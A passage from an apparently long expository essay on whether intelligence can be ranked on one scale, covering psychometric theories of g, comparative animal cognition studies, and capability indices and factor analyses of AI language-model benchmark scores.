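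Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck raised empirical objections to sampling theory. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, though they should need few bonds. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, while some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly. Brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability, but sampling theory predicts general impairment. Conway and colleagues add that Thomson never specified what the bonds are. Still, the correlations alone can't settle the matter. In *Measuring mental capacity*, Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary found that a modern version of the bonds model and the g model were statistically indistinguishable.

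Van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities become correlated because they help one another to develop. A better short-term memory helps a child to learn better strategies, and better strategies make short-term memory more efficient. The researchers compare a mind to a lake in which many species thrive together because each supports the others, with no single factor that makes the lake good. Their equation for the growth of ability x_i is

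dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i (x_i/K_i) Σ M_ij x_j

Here a_i sets the speed of growth, K_i is the level ability i would reach alone, and M_ij is how strongly ability j raises it. Growth stops when x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij x_j, so each ability ends up above K_i by the total increase it gets from the others.

The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each and drew all the limits K_i independently. With no help between abilities, the final scores were uncorrelated. With every M_ij set to 0.05, the correlations were close to 0.5 and a single factor fitted the scores. The average ability reached about 12, four times its own limit of 3. As with Ann and Ben, equal overall performance can have different origins, such as an exceptional memory in one person and exceptional language in another. The model can also explain why test scores in the first three years of life fail to predict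 scores at 18, since where a child starts has no effect on where growth stops. But the simulation shows only that mutual help could produce the positive manifold, and the researchers did not fit the model to real test scores.

The psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published process overlap theory in 2016. Like Thomson, they hold that test scores correlate because the tests draw on overlapping processes, but they identify some of these processes. Many kinds of test involve executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, while fewer involve verbal or spatial processes. No process is necessary for every item on every test.

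In Kovacs and Conway's model, strength in one domain can't make up for weakness in another. Suppose a person must get both the executive part and the spatial part of a puzzle right to solve it. Someone with a 50% chance on the executive part and a 90% chance on the spatial part solves it 45% of the time, and perfect spatial skill would raise this only to 50%. Weak executive processes therefore lower scores on many kinds of tests. In *What Is IQ?*, Kovacs and Conway treat IQ as an index, like a price index, which statisticians calculate from the prices of many goods and which doesn't cause any of those prices.

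### The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, Gardner and Gould

Explaining the correlations in a large test battery takes more than one factor. Vocabulary, for example, correlates more strongly with general knowledge than with mental rotation, although all three correlate positively. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model, built from many factor analyses, arranges abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains narrow abilities, more than 100 of them in the version described in *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication*. The middle layer contains nine broad abilities, including acquired knowledge, short-term memory, processing speed and visuospatial ability. The broad abilities also correlate with one another, and the top layer, g, summarises what they share.

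Nearly all major IQ tests now follow this model, according to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025). It lets a psychologist report both an overall score and an ability profile. Conway and colleagues caution that the model describes very well how abilities vary together but is not a theory of how anyone thinks. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated abilities that helped others in their own group more than those in other groups, and obtained a similar hierarchy without including a general ability.

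In *Frames of Mind* (1983), the American psychologist Howard Gardner proposed replacing the general factor with several relatively independent intelligences, including linguistic, logical-mathematical, musical, spatial and bodily ones. He relied less on test scores than on studies of prodigies, people with one outstanding talent, and brain injuries that destroy one ability but spare others. Psychometricians reply that most of these abilities correlate when measured, and that those that don't, such as athletic skill, are talents rather than intelligence.

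In Spearman's data, music, which Gardner counts as a separate intelligence, correlated at 0.63 with classics, but the best musician in the school was far from the top intellectually. Spearman saw no conflict, because a correlation allows exceptions. Gardner's cases show that a person can be strong in one ability and weak in another, but not that abilities are unrelated in the population, and the positive manifold is evidence that they are related. The psychometricians' second reply is weaker, because excluding the talents that don't fit g can't show that g covers all intelligence.

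The biologist Stephen Jay Gould attacked g itself in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accused its defenders of reification, meaning that they treated a mathematical summary as a thing in the head. He also argued that the same correlations permit a description with no general factor. Suppose two verbal tests correlate at 0.6, two mathematical tests also correlate at 0.6, and each verbal test correlates at 0.3 with each mathematical one. Two descriptions fit equally well:

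- All four tests load 0.67 on a general factor. On another factor, which contrasts the two kinds of test, the verbal tests load 0.39 and the mathematical ones −0.39.
- The verbal tests load 0.75 on a verbal factor and 0.20 on a mathematical factor, and the mathematical tests do the reverse.

Switching between the two descriptions is called rotation, and it doesn't change the predicted correlations. Psychometricians answer that the second description hides the general factor by forcing the verbal and mathematical factors to be uncorrelated. Without that restriction, each test loads 0.77 on its own factor and zero on the other, and the two factors correlate at 0.5. A higher-level factor, g, can then account for that correlation, as it does in the CHC model.

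As Gould argued, factor analysis cannot prove that g is a cause. But his critics correctly reply that rotating the factors doesn't remove the positive correlations between test scores, which still need an explanation. They also point out that g predicts school achievement, job performance, income and length of life, though it could do so even if it were only a summary of test scores and not a cause.

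### Weaker correlations at higher ability

Spearman suspected that g matters less among abler people. Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis*, combined 408 studies spanning 100 years and found that the correlations between tests and the tests' loadings on g decrease as ability increases.

Two large German analyses have since produced the same result. In *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan*, Breit, Brunner and colleagues (2025) analyzed the scores of 4,129 people on the Wechsler tests, the most widely used intelligence tests. In every age group, and especially among young adults, specific abilities were less closely linked to g in people of higher ability. *General Intelligence Contributions to Cognitive Performance Across Ability Levels and Age* covers 42,207 children and adolescents in 29 samples.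 Loadings on g again fell as ability rose (coefficient −0.046, 95% confidence interval −0.064 to −0.028), while age had no consistent effect.

Process overlap theory offers an explanation. If weak executive processes limit a person on most tests, most of their scores will be low. Once those processes are strong enough, the scores depend more on verbal, spatial and other specific skills, which can differ widely.

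The tests may simply have too few hard questions, so that very able people bunch near the top of some of them, which weakens the correlations there. The result also depends on the spacing of scores, which test publishers partly choose, as they do with IQ. Stretching the upper end of a scale can strengthen or weaken its apparent link with g. The finding has appeared with many different tests, so a flaw in one test can't explain it, but all of them could share the same flaw.

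Whatever the cause, a single score describes people with higher ability less well, so anyone who extends the human scale upwards starts from the range where it describes people worst. Petrova (2026), in *Why a single IQ score may not capture your true brainpower*, reports that Breit and colleagues want psychologists to use margins of error that vary with age and ability.

### From differences between people to an amount in one mind

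The general factor, g, is calculated from correlations between test scores across many people, so it cannot be found from one person's scores alone. An ability that everyone has to the same degree does not contribute to g, even if it takes a great deal of intelligence. For example, nearly every adult can follow an ordinary conversation, but a test on which everyone gets full marks cannot correlate with any other test. So g leaves out much of what humans have in common, which may be what separates them from other kinds of mind.

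The strength of g can also differ between groups and periods. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* compares two German-speaking samples, totaling 1,267 people, from 2005 and 2024. A single factor explained substantially less of the variance in 2024. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (2025) finds no meaningful change among Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers tested between 1992 and 2016. Applicants for such jobs are a selected group, so both results may be right.

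There could still be an amount of intelligence inside each person. If processing speed had turned out to be the single cause of g, a mind would have a certain speed whether or not other minds existed, and a machine could be a thousand times faster. That would be a good reason to extend the scale past all humans. Under the other explanations, a person's g is more like Ann's total on the dice, which is a real sum of real elements but doesn't show which elements she has.

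Even the sum of test scores becomes hard to interpret outside the human population. Suppose a program scores 12 standard deviations above the human average in arithmetic and exactly average on three other tests. Its mean score is 3 standard deviations above average, the same as that of a person who scores 3 above on all four. Among humans, the positive correlations between tests (the positive manifold) make the program's profile extraordinarily unlikely, so a high mean usually indicates broad ability, but it need not do so for a program. Whether AI models have a general factor of their own is a separate question, and a factor found among them need not be the same as the human one.

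The positive manifold is also consistent with scales that have a maximum and scales that don't. Researchers usually assume a normal curve for g, which has no upper end, but the curve is a convention, as it is for IQ. In Thomson's model, a mind with a fixed stock of bonds reaches its maximum when it has them all, though a mind with a larger stock could go further. In the simulation of mutual help, the abilities level off when each M_ij is 0.05. If each were above 1/15, or about 0.067, the 16 abilities would grow without limit, which van der Maas and colleagues dismiss as unrealistic.

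## Whether animal species can be ranked by intelligence

The general factor describes how people differ from one another, but placing a mouse, a crow and a human on one scale requires comparing species. For centuries, naturalists used the *scala naturae*, or ladder of nature, which goes back to Aristotle and ranks every living thing, with humans above all other animals. Yudkowsky's line from mouse to chimpanzee to human follows the same order.

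### The ladder and the tree

Darwin's theory replaced the ladder with a tree, but psychologists still wrote about "higher" and "lower" animals well into the 20th century. William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell objected in an influential 1969 article, and Macphail (1987) summarises their argument in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*. Living species are at the tips of the tree's branches. Rats do not descend from goldfish, and humans do not descend from any living monkey. The goldfish and rat lineages have been evolving for the same length of time since they split. Fish, rat, monkey and human therefore do not form a series, and a difference in how goldfish and rats learn is not evidence of a step from fish to mammals.

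This is correct, but it is an argument about descent and does not rule out ranking species by intelligence. One cousin can be taller than another even though neither is the other's ancestor.

Macphail described a condition under which species could be ranked on something like the ladder. If every lineage had to acquire the same mental devices in the same order, because each device needs the earlier ones, species on any branch could be at earlier or later stages of one progression. Biologists call this kind of progress anagenesis. *Anangenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology* defends both anagenesis and a modified ladder, made of levels of complexity, against Hodos and Campbell. Macphail was more cautious. He thought it reasonable to call one species more intelligent than another if it can solve a wider range of problems, but the two might have reached their abilities by quite different paths.

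### Bitterman's comparisons of learning

Hodos and Campbell mainly criticized M. E. Bitterman, who compared learning in goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike had already tested several kinds of animal and found that monkeys learned more than cats, and faster, but he suspected that all animals learn by the same processes. In *The Comparative Analysis of Learning*, Bitterman (1975) set out to check this by asking whether the same change in conditions had the same effect on different species, rather than by counting errors.

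In one type of experiment, a goldfish chooses between red and green. Red brings food on a random 70% of trials and green on the other 30%. The fish typically comes to choose red 70% of the time, so its first choice is right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of trials. Choosing red every time would be right on 70%, and rats and monkeys tend to do that. The fish's habit looks less intelligent, though it made little difference here, because a fish that chose wrongly could correct itself and still get the food.

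Another experiment changed the size of the reward. Rats that had run down an alley for 256 food pellets slowed abruptly when the reward fell to 16, and became slower than rats that had always received 16. Goldfish that had swum for 40 worms did not slow when they got four. Bitterman inferred that rats form expectations, which can be disappointed, while fish merely connect a stimulus with a response.

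In 1965 Bitterman labelled animals "ratlike" or "fishlike" by how they behaved in choice problems, and wrote of ascending the phyletic scale. The label could depend on the task, as with turtles, which were ratlike in problems about places and fishlike in problems about colours. In his reply to Hodos and Campbell, he argued that distant relatives can still provide evidence about evolution. If two living species share a way of learning, their common ancestor probably had it too, unless each evolved it separately. He also thought any difference in learning between two species would be important, because most psychologists assumed there were none.

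Some of his results do fit a series, with pigeons between fish and rats. Pigeons resemble goldfish in the 70:30 experiment and rats in another, where animals that had received larger rewards gave up sooner once the rewards stopped. But it is hard to see why giving up sooner after a large reward, or reacting badly to 16 pellets, should count as more intelligent.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

An animal can fail a test for reasons that have nothing to do with intelligence. It may not see the colours well, may lack hands, or may not want the food. Bitterman called these contextual variables. Experimenters cannot make a rat and a goldfish equally hungry, so Bitterman proposed varying the conditions instead of equalising them. If fish fail a task at every level of hunger, and rats succeed at every level, hunger probably doesn't explain the difference. The experimenter must then do the same for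 the type of food, the effort required, the delay between trials and the combinations of all these. Macphail notes that researchers have rarely done this.

A British psychologist surveyed the experiments on vertebrates and concluded that none had demonstrated a difference in intellect between any two non-human species. He proposed adopting the null hypothesis of "no differences, either qualitative or quantitative, among vertebrates", as quoted in the editorial *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (2021). He made an exception for humans, who he believed have an inborn device for acquiring language. In *Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985), he considered two other explanations for the failure to find differences, but found convincing evidence for neither: that psychologists had exaggerated the role of contextual variables, and that each species has learning mechanisms too specialised to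 compare.

Psychologists have repeatedly found abilities in species that had failed an earlier test for them. Bitterman, for example, had denied that goldfish can connect one stimulus with another, but later showed that they can. The fish first saw horizontal lines on red and vertical lines on green. If they then learned that horizontal lines brought food, they were quicker to learn that red did too. Results can also vary within a species when the test changes. Rats sometimes slow down after a cut in reward, but they don't when an experimenter switches them from a strong to a weak sugar solution in a runway.

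Macphail's standard of proof is very hard to meet, since a critic can always suggest one more contextual variable. Thomas, in a commentary published with Macphail's article, called it unfair to demand consistent reports of failure when journals seldom publish failures. The null hypothesis is also a strong claim. The lack of a proven difference between a carp and a chimpanzee does not show that they are equally intelligent, especially when the tests have been crude. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020) reviews newer research on birds and concludes that species do differ.

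The hypothesis also depends on what Macphail counted as intelligence. He imagined a songbird and another bird that perform equally well in every laboratory test, though only the songbird can learn songs. In his view the two are equally intelligent, because song learning has no bearing on general problem-solving. Psychometricians similarly classify Gardner's athletic intelligence as a talent. Someone who counts song learning as intelligence could accept all of Macphail's data and still reject his conclusion.

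### A ranking of primates

One answer to the problem of contextual variables is to use many different tests. Poor eyesight might explain why a species fails one test, but it is a less likely explanation if the species also does badly on tests that make quite different demands. *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?* (Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson, 2006) applied this idea to primates, which rely mostly on vision and can use their hands.

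They collected published experiments on 24 genera, or groups of closely related species. The experiments covered nine kinds of problem. In one, the animal had to work food off a bent wire, sometimes by pushing it away first. Others required it to pick the odd object out of three, remember where food was hidden, or find which of several crossed strings led to food. Within these nine kinds, the researchers separated 30 procedures and compared genera only if they had gone through the same one. Each procedure gave a ranking, and the researchers fitted a model to all 30:

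Z = θ + η + ε

Here Z is how well a genus performs in a given procedure, θ is its overall ability, η is any special strength or weakness on that kind of problem, and ε is random error. η would be large if each genus excelled at its own kind of problem, but none of the η terms differed reliably from zero. A single number for each genus correctly predicted 194 of the 229 comparisons between two genera, or 84.7%. The great apes (chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans) performed better than every other group.

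This is the best evidence for a ranking, but the figure of 84.7% somewhat overstates its strength, because the researchers fitted the numbers to the same comparisons they then predicted. They also left out procedures in which all genera did equally well. The result therefore shows that when genera differ, they mostly rank in the same order, but it does not show how often they differ. None of the problems was social, and all of them required sight.

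The order doesn't quite follow the old ladder of species either. Gibbons are more closely related to humans than Old World monkeys such as macaques and baboons are, but the model estimated a 51% probability that gibbons perform worse than those monkeys. Macaques also outperformed all three great apes in one procedure, perhaps because the objects were in clear plastic bins, which later work found very distracting for some species.

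Deaner and colleagues reject ranking animals on a one-dimensional scale of intelligence, even though their model has one dimension, θ. They argue that θ might not be a single ability, because a few separate abilities could produce the same result if they tended to evolve together.

Observing animals in the wild avoids the problem of unfair apparatus. *Taxonomic counts of cognition in the wild* (2010) describes counts of how often scientists have seen each group of birds or primates invent new behaviour, use tools, deceive others or learn from others. Groups with high counts for one of these behaviours tend to have high counts for the rest, which also suggests some general process, though animals that scientists watch more closely may score higher on all of them.

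### Brain size and self-control

If species do differ in general ability, brain size might explain why. Deaner told Discover magazine that the primate results favour absolute brain size over brain size adjusted for body size. The largest experimental test came in 2014, when Evan MacLean and colleagues gave two tasks to 567 animals of 36 species, as *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes.

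In the A-not-B task, an animal gets used to finding food in one place and then watches someone move it to another. It fails if it searches the old place. In the cylinder task, the animal first learns to take food out of an opaque tube through the open ends. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal fails if it reaches straight for the food and hits the wall. Absolute brain volume predicted success best, while the size of a species' social groups predicted it poorly.

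Studies of birds soon complicated this. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these members of the crow family match great apes on the cylinder task with much smaller brains. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* found that an even smaller bird also performed well. *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation* found that cats did as well as apes, and that the size of the apparatus mattered but brain size did not. Parrots are among the best animals at giving up a small reward now for a larger one later, yet Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2017), in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, asked whether the cylinder task is a poor measure of motor self-regulation.

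These ties at the top are hard to interpret. Great apes have nearly perfect scores on the cylinder task, so a species with far better self-control could not score much higher. The task also requires an animal to hold back only one movement, which is much less demanding than planning or waiting.

*Self-control has a social role in primates* (2025) reanalysed the A-not-B results. Monkeys and apes reliably chose the correct cup more often than the third of the time expected from guessing among three cups, but lemurs and their relatives, rodents and birds did not. On this task, brain size predicted scores among monkeys and apes but not among other mammals. The paper's conclusion that only monkeys and apes can inhibit a strong impulse goes too far on this evidence, since the comparison included only three bird species and crows have done well on the cylinder task. The reanalysis still shows how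 much a ranking can depend on the choice of test, even when both tests are meant to measure the same thing.

### Apes and two-year-old children

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half on the same 16 tasks. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as following hidden food as it moved, comparing quantities and using a stick as a tool. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze, understanding a hint about where food was and copying a solution. Human brains are about three times as large as those of great apes. If the larger brain simply provides more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead by a similar margin on both kinds of task.

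| | Physical tasks, correct | Social tasks, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | 33–36% |

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, which let children learn what other people in their culture know. A human adult would also outperform a chimpanzee on most physical problems, but largely because of years of such learning.

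The social tasks may have favoured the children because a human experimenter gave the hints and gazed at the targets, so the apes had to interpret the behaviour of another species. The apes had grown up in close contact with people, but this only partly removes the problem.

Although the study is often cited against a single scale, its average scores do put the three groups in order. The children did at least as well as the chimpanzees on both physical and social tasks, and the chimpanzees did at least as well as the orangutans. The order breaks down only on individual tasks. Chimpanzees beat the children at tracking food that changed places, adding up quantities and using the stick. Whether two species can be ranked may therefore depend on how finely the tester divides their abilities. The results do rule out a single amount of general intelligence as the explanation for the differences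 between these groups, because species accounted for 14% of the variance in physical scores and 72% in social scores.

### Individuals and species

Species can differ in general ability even if the members of each species do not differ from one another on a general factor. In an invented example, chimpanzees score either 70 or 90 on a memory test and either 70 or 90 on a tool test, with all four combinations equally common. Lemurs score 20 or 40 on each test in the same way. Neither species has a general factor, because an individual's memory score does not predict its tool score. Yet chimpanzees average 80 on both tests and lemurs average 30, so chimpanzees rank higher on both. Conversely, within each of two bird species, individuals that do well on one test might also do well on the other, even though one species averages higher on the first test and the other species averages higher on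 the second.

Evidence about species therefore can't establish a general factor among individuals. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* makes this point about the results for primate genera, saying they might reflect shared mental mechanisms or some accidental association, and calls for detailed studies within species.

In *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017), Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik reviewed existing studies and found them consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. They picture an animal's mind as a mixture of skills that develop automatically and skills that it learns until they become automatic. The mixture varies widely between species. Some of the best evidence comes from mice. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports that their scores on five learning tasks all correlated positively, and that the first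 factor accounted for 38–43% of the variance. Most birds tested so far show a similar pattern, but two factors were needed to explain the scores of song sparrows. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* reports that the first factor accounted for 30–60% of the variance in several animal studies, compared with about 40% in humans.

These percentages make animals look more like humans than the correlations do. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues, 2020) combined 555 correlations between cognitive tests in animals and found an average of 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in humans. With few tests, even weak correlations produce a factor that accounts for a large share of the variance. If six tests all correlate at 0.185, the best weighted sum accounts for (1 + 5 × 0.185)/6,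 or 32%, of their variance, while six uncorrelated tests would give 17%. By the same formula, the figures for mice correspond to an average correlation of roughly 0.23 to 0.29.

Small samples make this worse. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* lists three studies that each looked for a single factor among 15 correlations. In these studies, 6, 8 and 12 of the correlations were below 0.25. Such studies typically test fewer than 20 animals. In a group of 20, scores on two unrelated tests will have a correlation above 0.25 or below −0.25 more than a quarter of the time.

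Poor measurement could also be hiding a stronger general factor. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* points out that nobody knows how reliable most animal tests are, so a low correlation might mean separate abilities or just imprecise scores. If the true correlation between two abilities were 0.45, as in humans, and 40% of the variance in each test reflected real differences between animals, the observed correlation would be 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18, almost exactly the average that Poirier and colleagues found. The evidence for a general factor within animal species is weaker than the human evidence, but researchers can't rule out one of the same strength until they retest the same animals more often.

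### Comparing minds of different origin

Animal species do not form a ladder of intelligence, so how closely a species is related to humans does not measure how intelligent it is. Crows can match apes at some tasks, even though the last common ancestor of the two lived more than 300 million years ago. And because fish, rats and humans are not successive steps in a series, nobody can extrapolate from them to what would come after humans.

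Minds with separate origins can still be compared. A cheetah runs faster than an ostrich, although neither descends from the other and their legs evolved differently. If one mind did at least as well as another on every task and better on some, it would be reasonable to call the first more intelligent, whether it evolved separately or was built in a computer laboratory.

The practical difficulty of comparing minds grows as they become more different. Deaner and colleagues chose primates because the same apparatus suits most of them. An octopus has a different body and senses, and a computer program may have no body at all, so such a program's failure to pull the right string would reveal nothing about its intelligence. Statistical estimates of ability do not remove this difficulty. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* warns that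 the usual methods estimate ability relative to the population tested, so results from different populations are not properly comparable, even if they took the same tests.

The animal evidence also gives little support to the idea that differences in intelligence can be measured as distances on a scale. The primate model used only rankings as data, and its numbers for overall ability have a unit because the researchers assumed a normal curve. The model can support the claim that great apes generally outperform lemurs at these problems, but it cannot show whether the gap between a lemur and a chimpanzee is larger or smaller than the gap between a chimpanzee and a human.

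## How far one number summarises AI systems

Language models, AI systems trained to predict and produce text, are easier to compare than animals because they can all take the same tests in the same form. Developers test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A capability index fits one number to each model's results on many benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. Like an IQ test, it is designed to measure a broad capability that is useful for many tasks.

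### Fitting a capability index

Most benchmarks can separate models for only a few years, because models soon score close to 100% on them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the index, which gets around this problem by linking benchmarks through the models that were tested on more than one of them. Suppose an old model scored 80% on an easy benchmark and 30% on a medium one, while a newer model scored 75% on the medium one and 20% on a hard one. These results show roughly how much harder the hard benchmark is than the easy one. We can then compare two other models even if one was tested only on the easy benchmark and the other only on the hard one.

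The formula is the logistic curve of the Rasch model, with a separate slope for each benchmark:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. In Ho and colleagues' results, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts a score of 18% for GPT-4 and 84% for GPT-5. With a slope of 1, it predicts 38% and 63%.

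Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them all to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a penalty for extreme values.

Many sets of numbers fit the data equally well. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the difficulty of one benchmark at 0 and its slope at 1. For the published index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

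These are the changes that leave an interval scale intact, so differences between index scores could be meaningful, but ratios aren't. Epoch AI says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That is true only if the logistic curve is right, and Ho and colleagues chose it mainly for simplicity. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine the intervals, as they do for IQ. The same results would fit a scale on which progress is exponential, as with Elo ratings and chess strength.

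Every benchmark in the index stops at 100%, but the index itself has no maximum, because its logistic curve places a score of 100% at infinity, as log-odds do. The way perfect scores are handled therefore affects the newest version of the index, as Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. If a model got everything right, its scores also wouldn't show how far its ability exceeded the difficulty of the benchmarks, so the index can keep rising only if people keep writing harder benchmarks.

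### Current scores and the yearly trend

According to Epoch AI, the index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, which include chess puzzles, creative writing, advanced mathematics, software repair and freelance projects. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2.

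| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 (fixed) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Among non-reasoning models, the top score has risen by 6 points a year.

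In November 2026 Epoch AI changed its statistical method, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new version gives better-justified margins of error and lets users compare two models directly. For example, it gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Both figures depend on the assumption that a single number describes each model's capability.

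That assumption predicts benchmark scores fairly well. The formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. But the errors followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Google's Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't fully describe what a model can do.

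### Factor analyses of language models

The index is one-dimensional by assumption, but factor analysis can test how many dimensions it takes to describe a set of scores. Burnell, Hao, Conway and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

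Later analyses gave more support to a single factor. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed about 100 publicly available models. The first principal component, the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variance, accounted for about 80% of the variance, and the first three components together for about 97%. Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied 591 models on 12 tests. They found that scores on the tests were positively correlated, with a strong general factor and a smaller factor for knowledge, reading and writing. Models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, scored higher on the general factor, though with diminishing returns. Many public models are modified copies of a few originals, so the sample is less informative than its size suggests.

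Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* repeated this kind of analysis in 2025 with the data behind the index. The first component captured about half the variance, about the same share as in human tests. Its listed weights were fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30, and all were positive, as they must be when all the correlations are positive.

The second component was only borderline significant. It had positive weights for tests of operating a computer and doing office work, and negative weights for tests of understanding video and solving the hardest mathematics problems. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five that scored lowest all came from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on models that write software and carry out long tasks, so this component probably reflects a company's priorities.

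Many scores were missing, and the analysis estimated each one from the five most similar models. A model whose known scores were high therefore usually received high estimates for its missing ones, which probably made the first component look somewhat stronger than it is.

### What makes benchmark scores rise together

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for a dominant first component. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate and each must be improved separately, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

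Comparing models from different years makes a general factor look strong whether or not it is. Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. IQ tests avoid this problem by comparing people of the same age, but the analyses of language models mix old and new models, and small and large ones.

Suppose a model's scores in mathematics and programming each equal its general level plus an independent speciality in that subject. If the general levels have a standard deviation of 10 points and the specialities one of 5, the two scores have a correlation of 100/(100 + 25), or 0.80. Among models released at about the same time, the general levels might have a standard deviation of only 2 points. The correlation then falls to 4/(4 + 25), or 0.14, even though the specialities vary as much as before. An index can therefore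 distinguish a 2026 model from a 2023 model very well but still be a poor description of how two models released in the same month differ.

The general factor could still reflect a real general ability that rises from year to year. Models of different sizes from the same family are better evidence, because their developer trained them with the same algorithms and data. The four sizes of Meta's first LLaMA model score about 96, 100, 107 and 110 on the index. Across three LLaMA families, Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that ten times the computing power adds about 0.39 units of capability, or roughly 9 index points, which resembles Altman's logarithmic formula. Meta did not need to work on each benchmark separately to get these gains. This favours the deep explanation, though all these models predate reasoning models.

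Other evidence favours the contingent one. Developers now spend heavily on specialised training data for particular industries, which would make little sense if improving one ability improved all the others. They also have a reason to train for the benchmarks that buyers look at. Epoch AI warns that this can inflate some models' index scores, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do it more aggressively.

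A benchmark unlike anything in the training data could help decide between the two explanations. If models with high index scores also did well on it, that would support the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what companies put in the training data, so they can't tell which benchmarks qualify. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the top models do badly on them, which would bias the selection of benchmarks.

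The choice of benchmarks affects a model's score even if developers don't train the model to do well on them. Ho and colleagues think their set leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also note that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight, even with the same questions. An index built mostly from programming tests would favour Claude models, and one with more mathematics would help their rivals.

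Specialised systems score low on any broad index. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model from 2023, scores about 96, while Llama 2-13B, a smaller general-purpose model from the same year, scores about 106, though their margins of error overlap. A program that only plays chess would also score low, as would Kelly's pocket calculator. This is reasonable if the index measures breadth, but a low score does not imply weakness at every task.

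If the contingent explanation is right, the index is more like a price index than a measurement of one thing. It could still rise for years, but each gain would need its own investment, so the rise would not show that a single capacity was growing.

### Models that tie on the index

The formula predicts that two models with the same capability will get the same score on every benchmark, whatever the benchmark's difficulty or slope. It also predicts that a model with higher capability will do better on all of them, but real models don't follow this rule.

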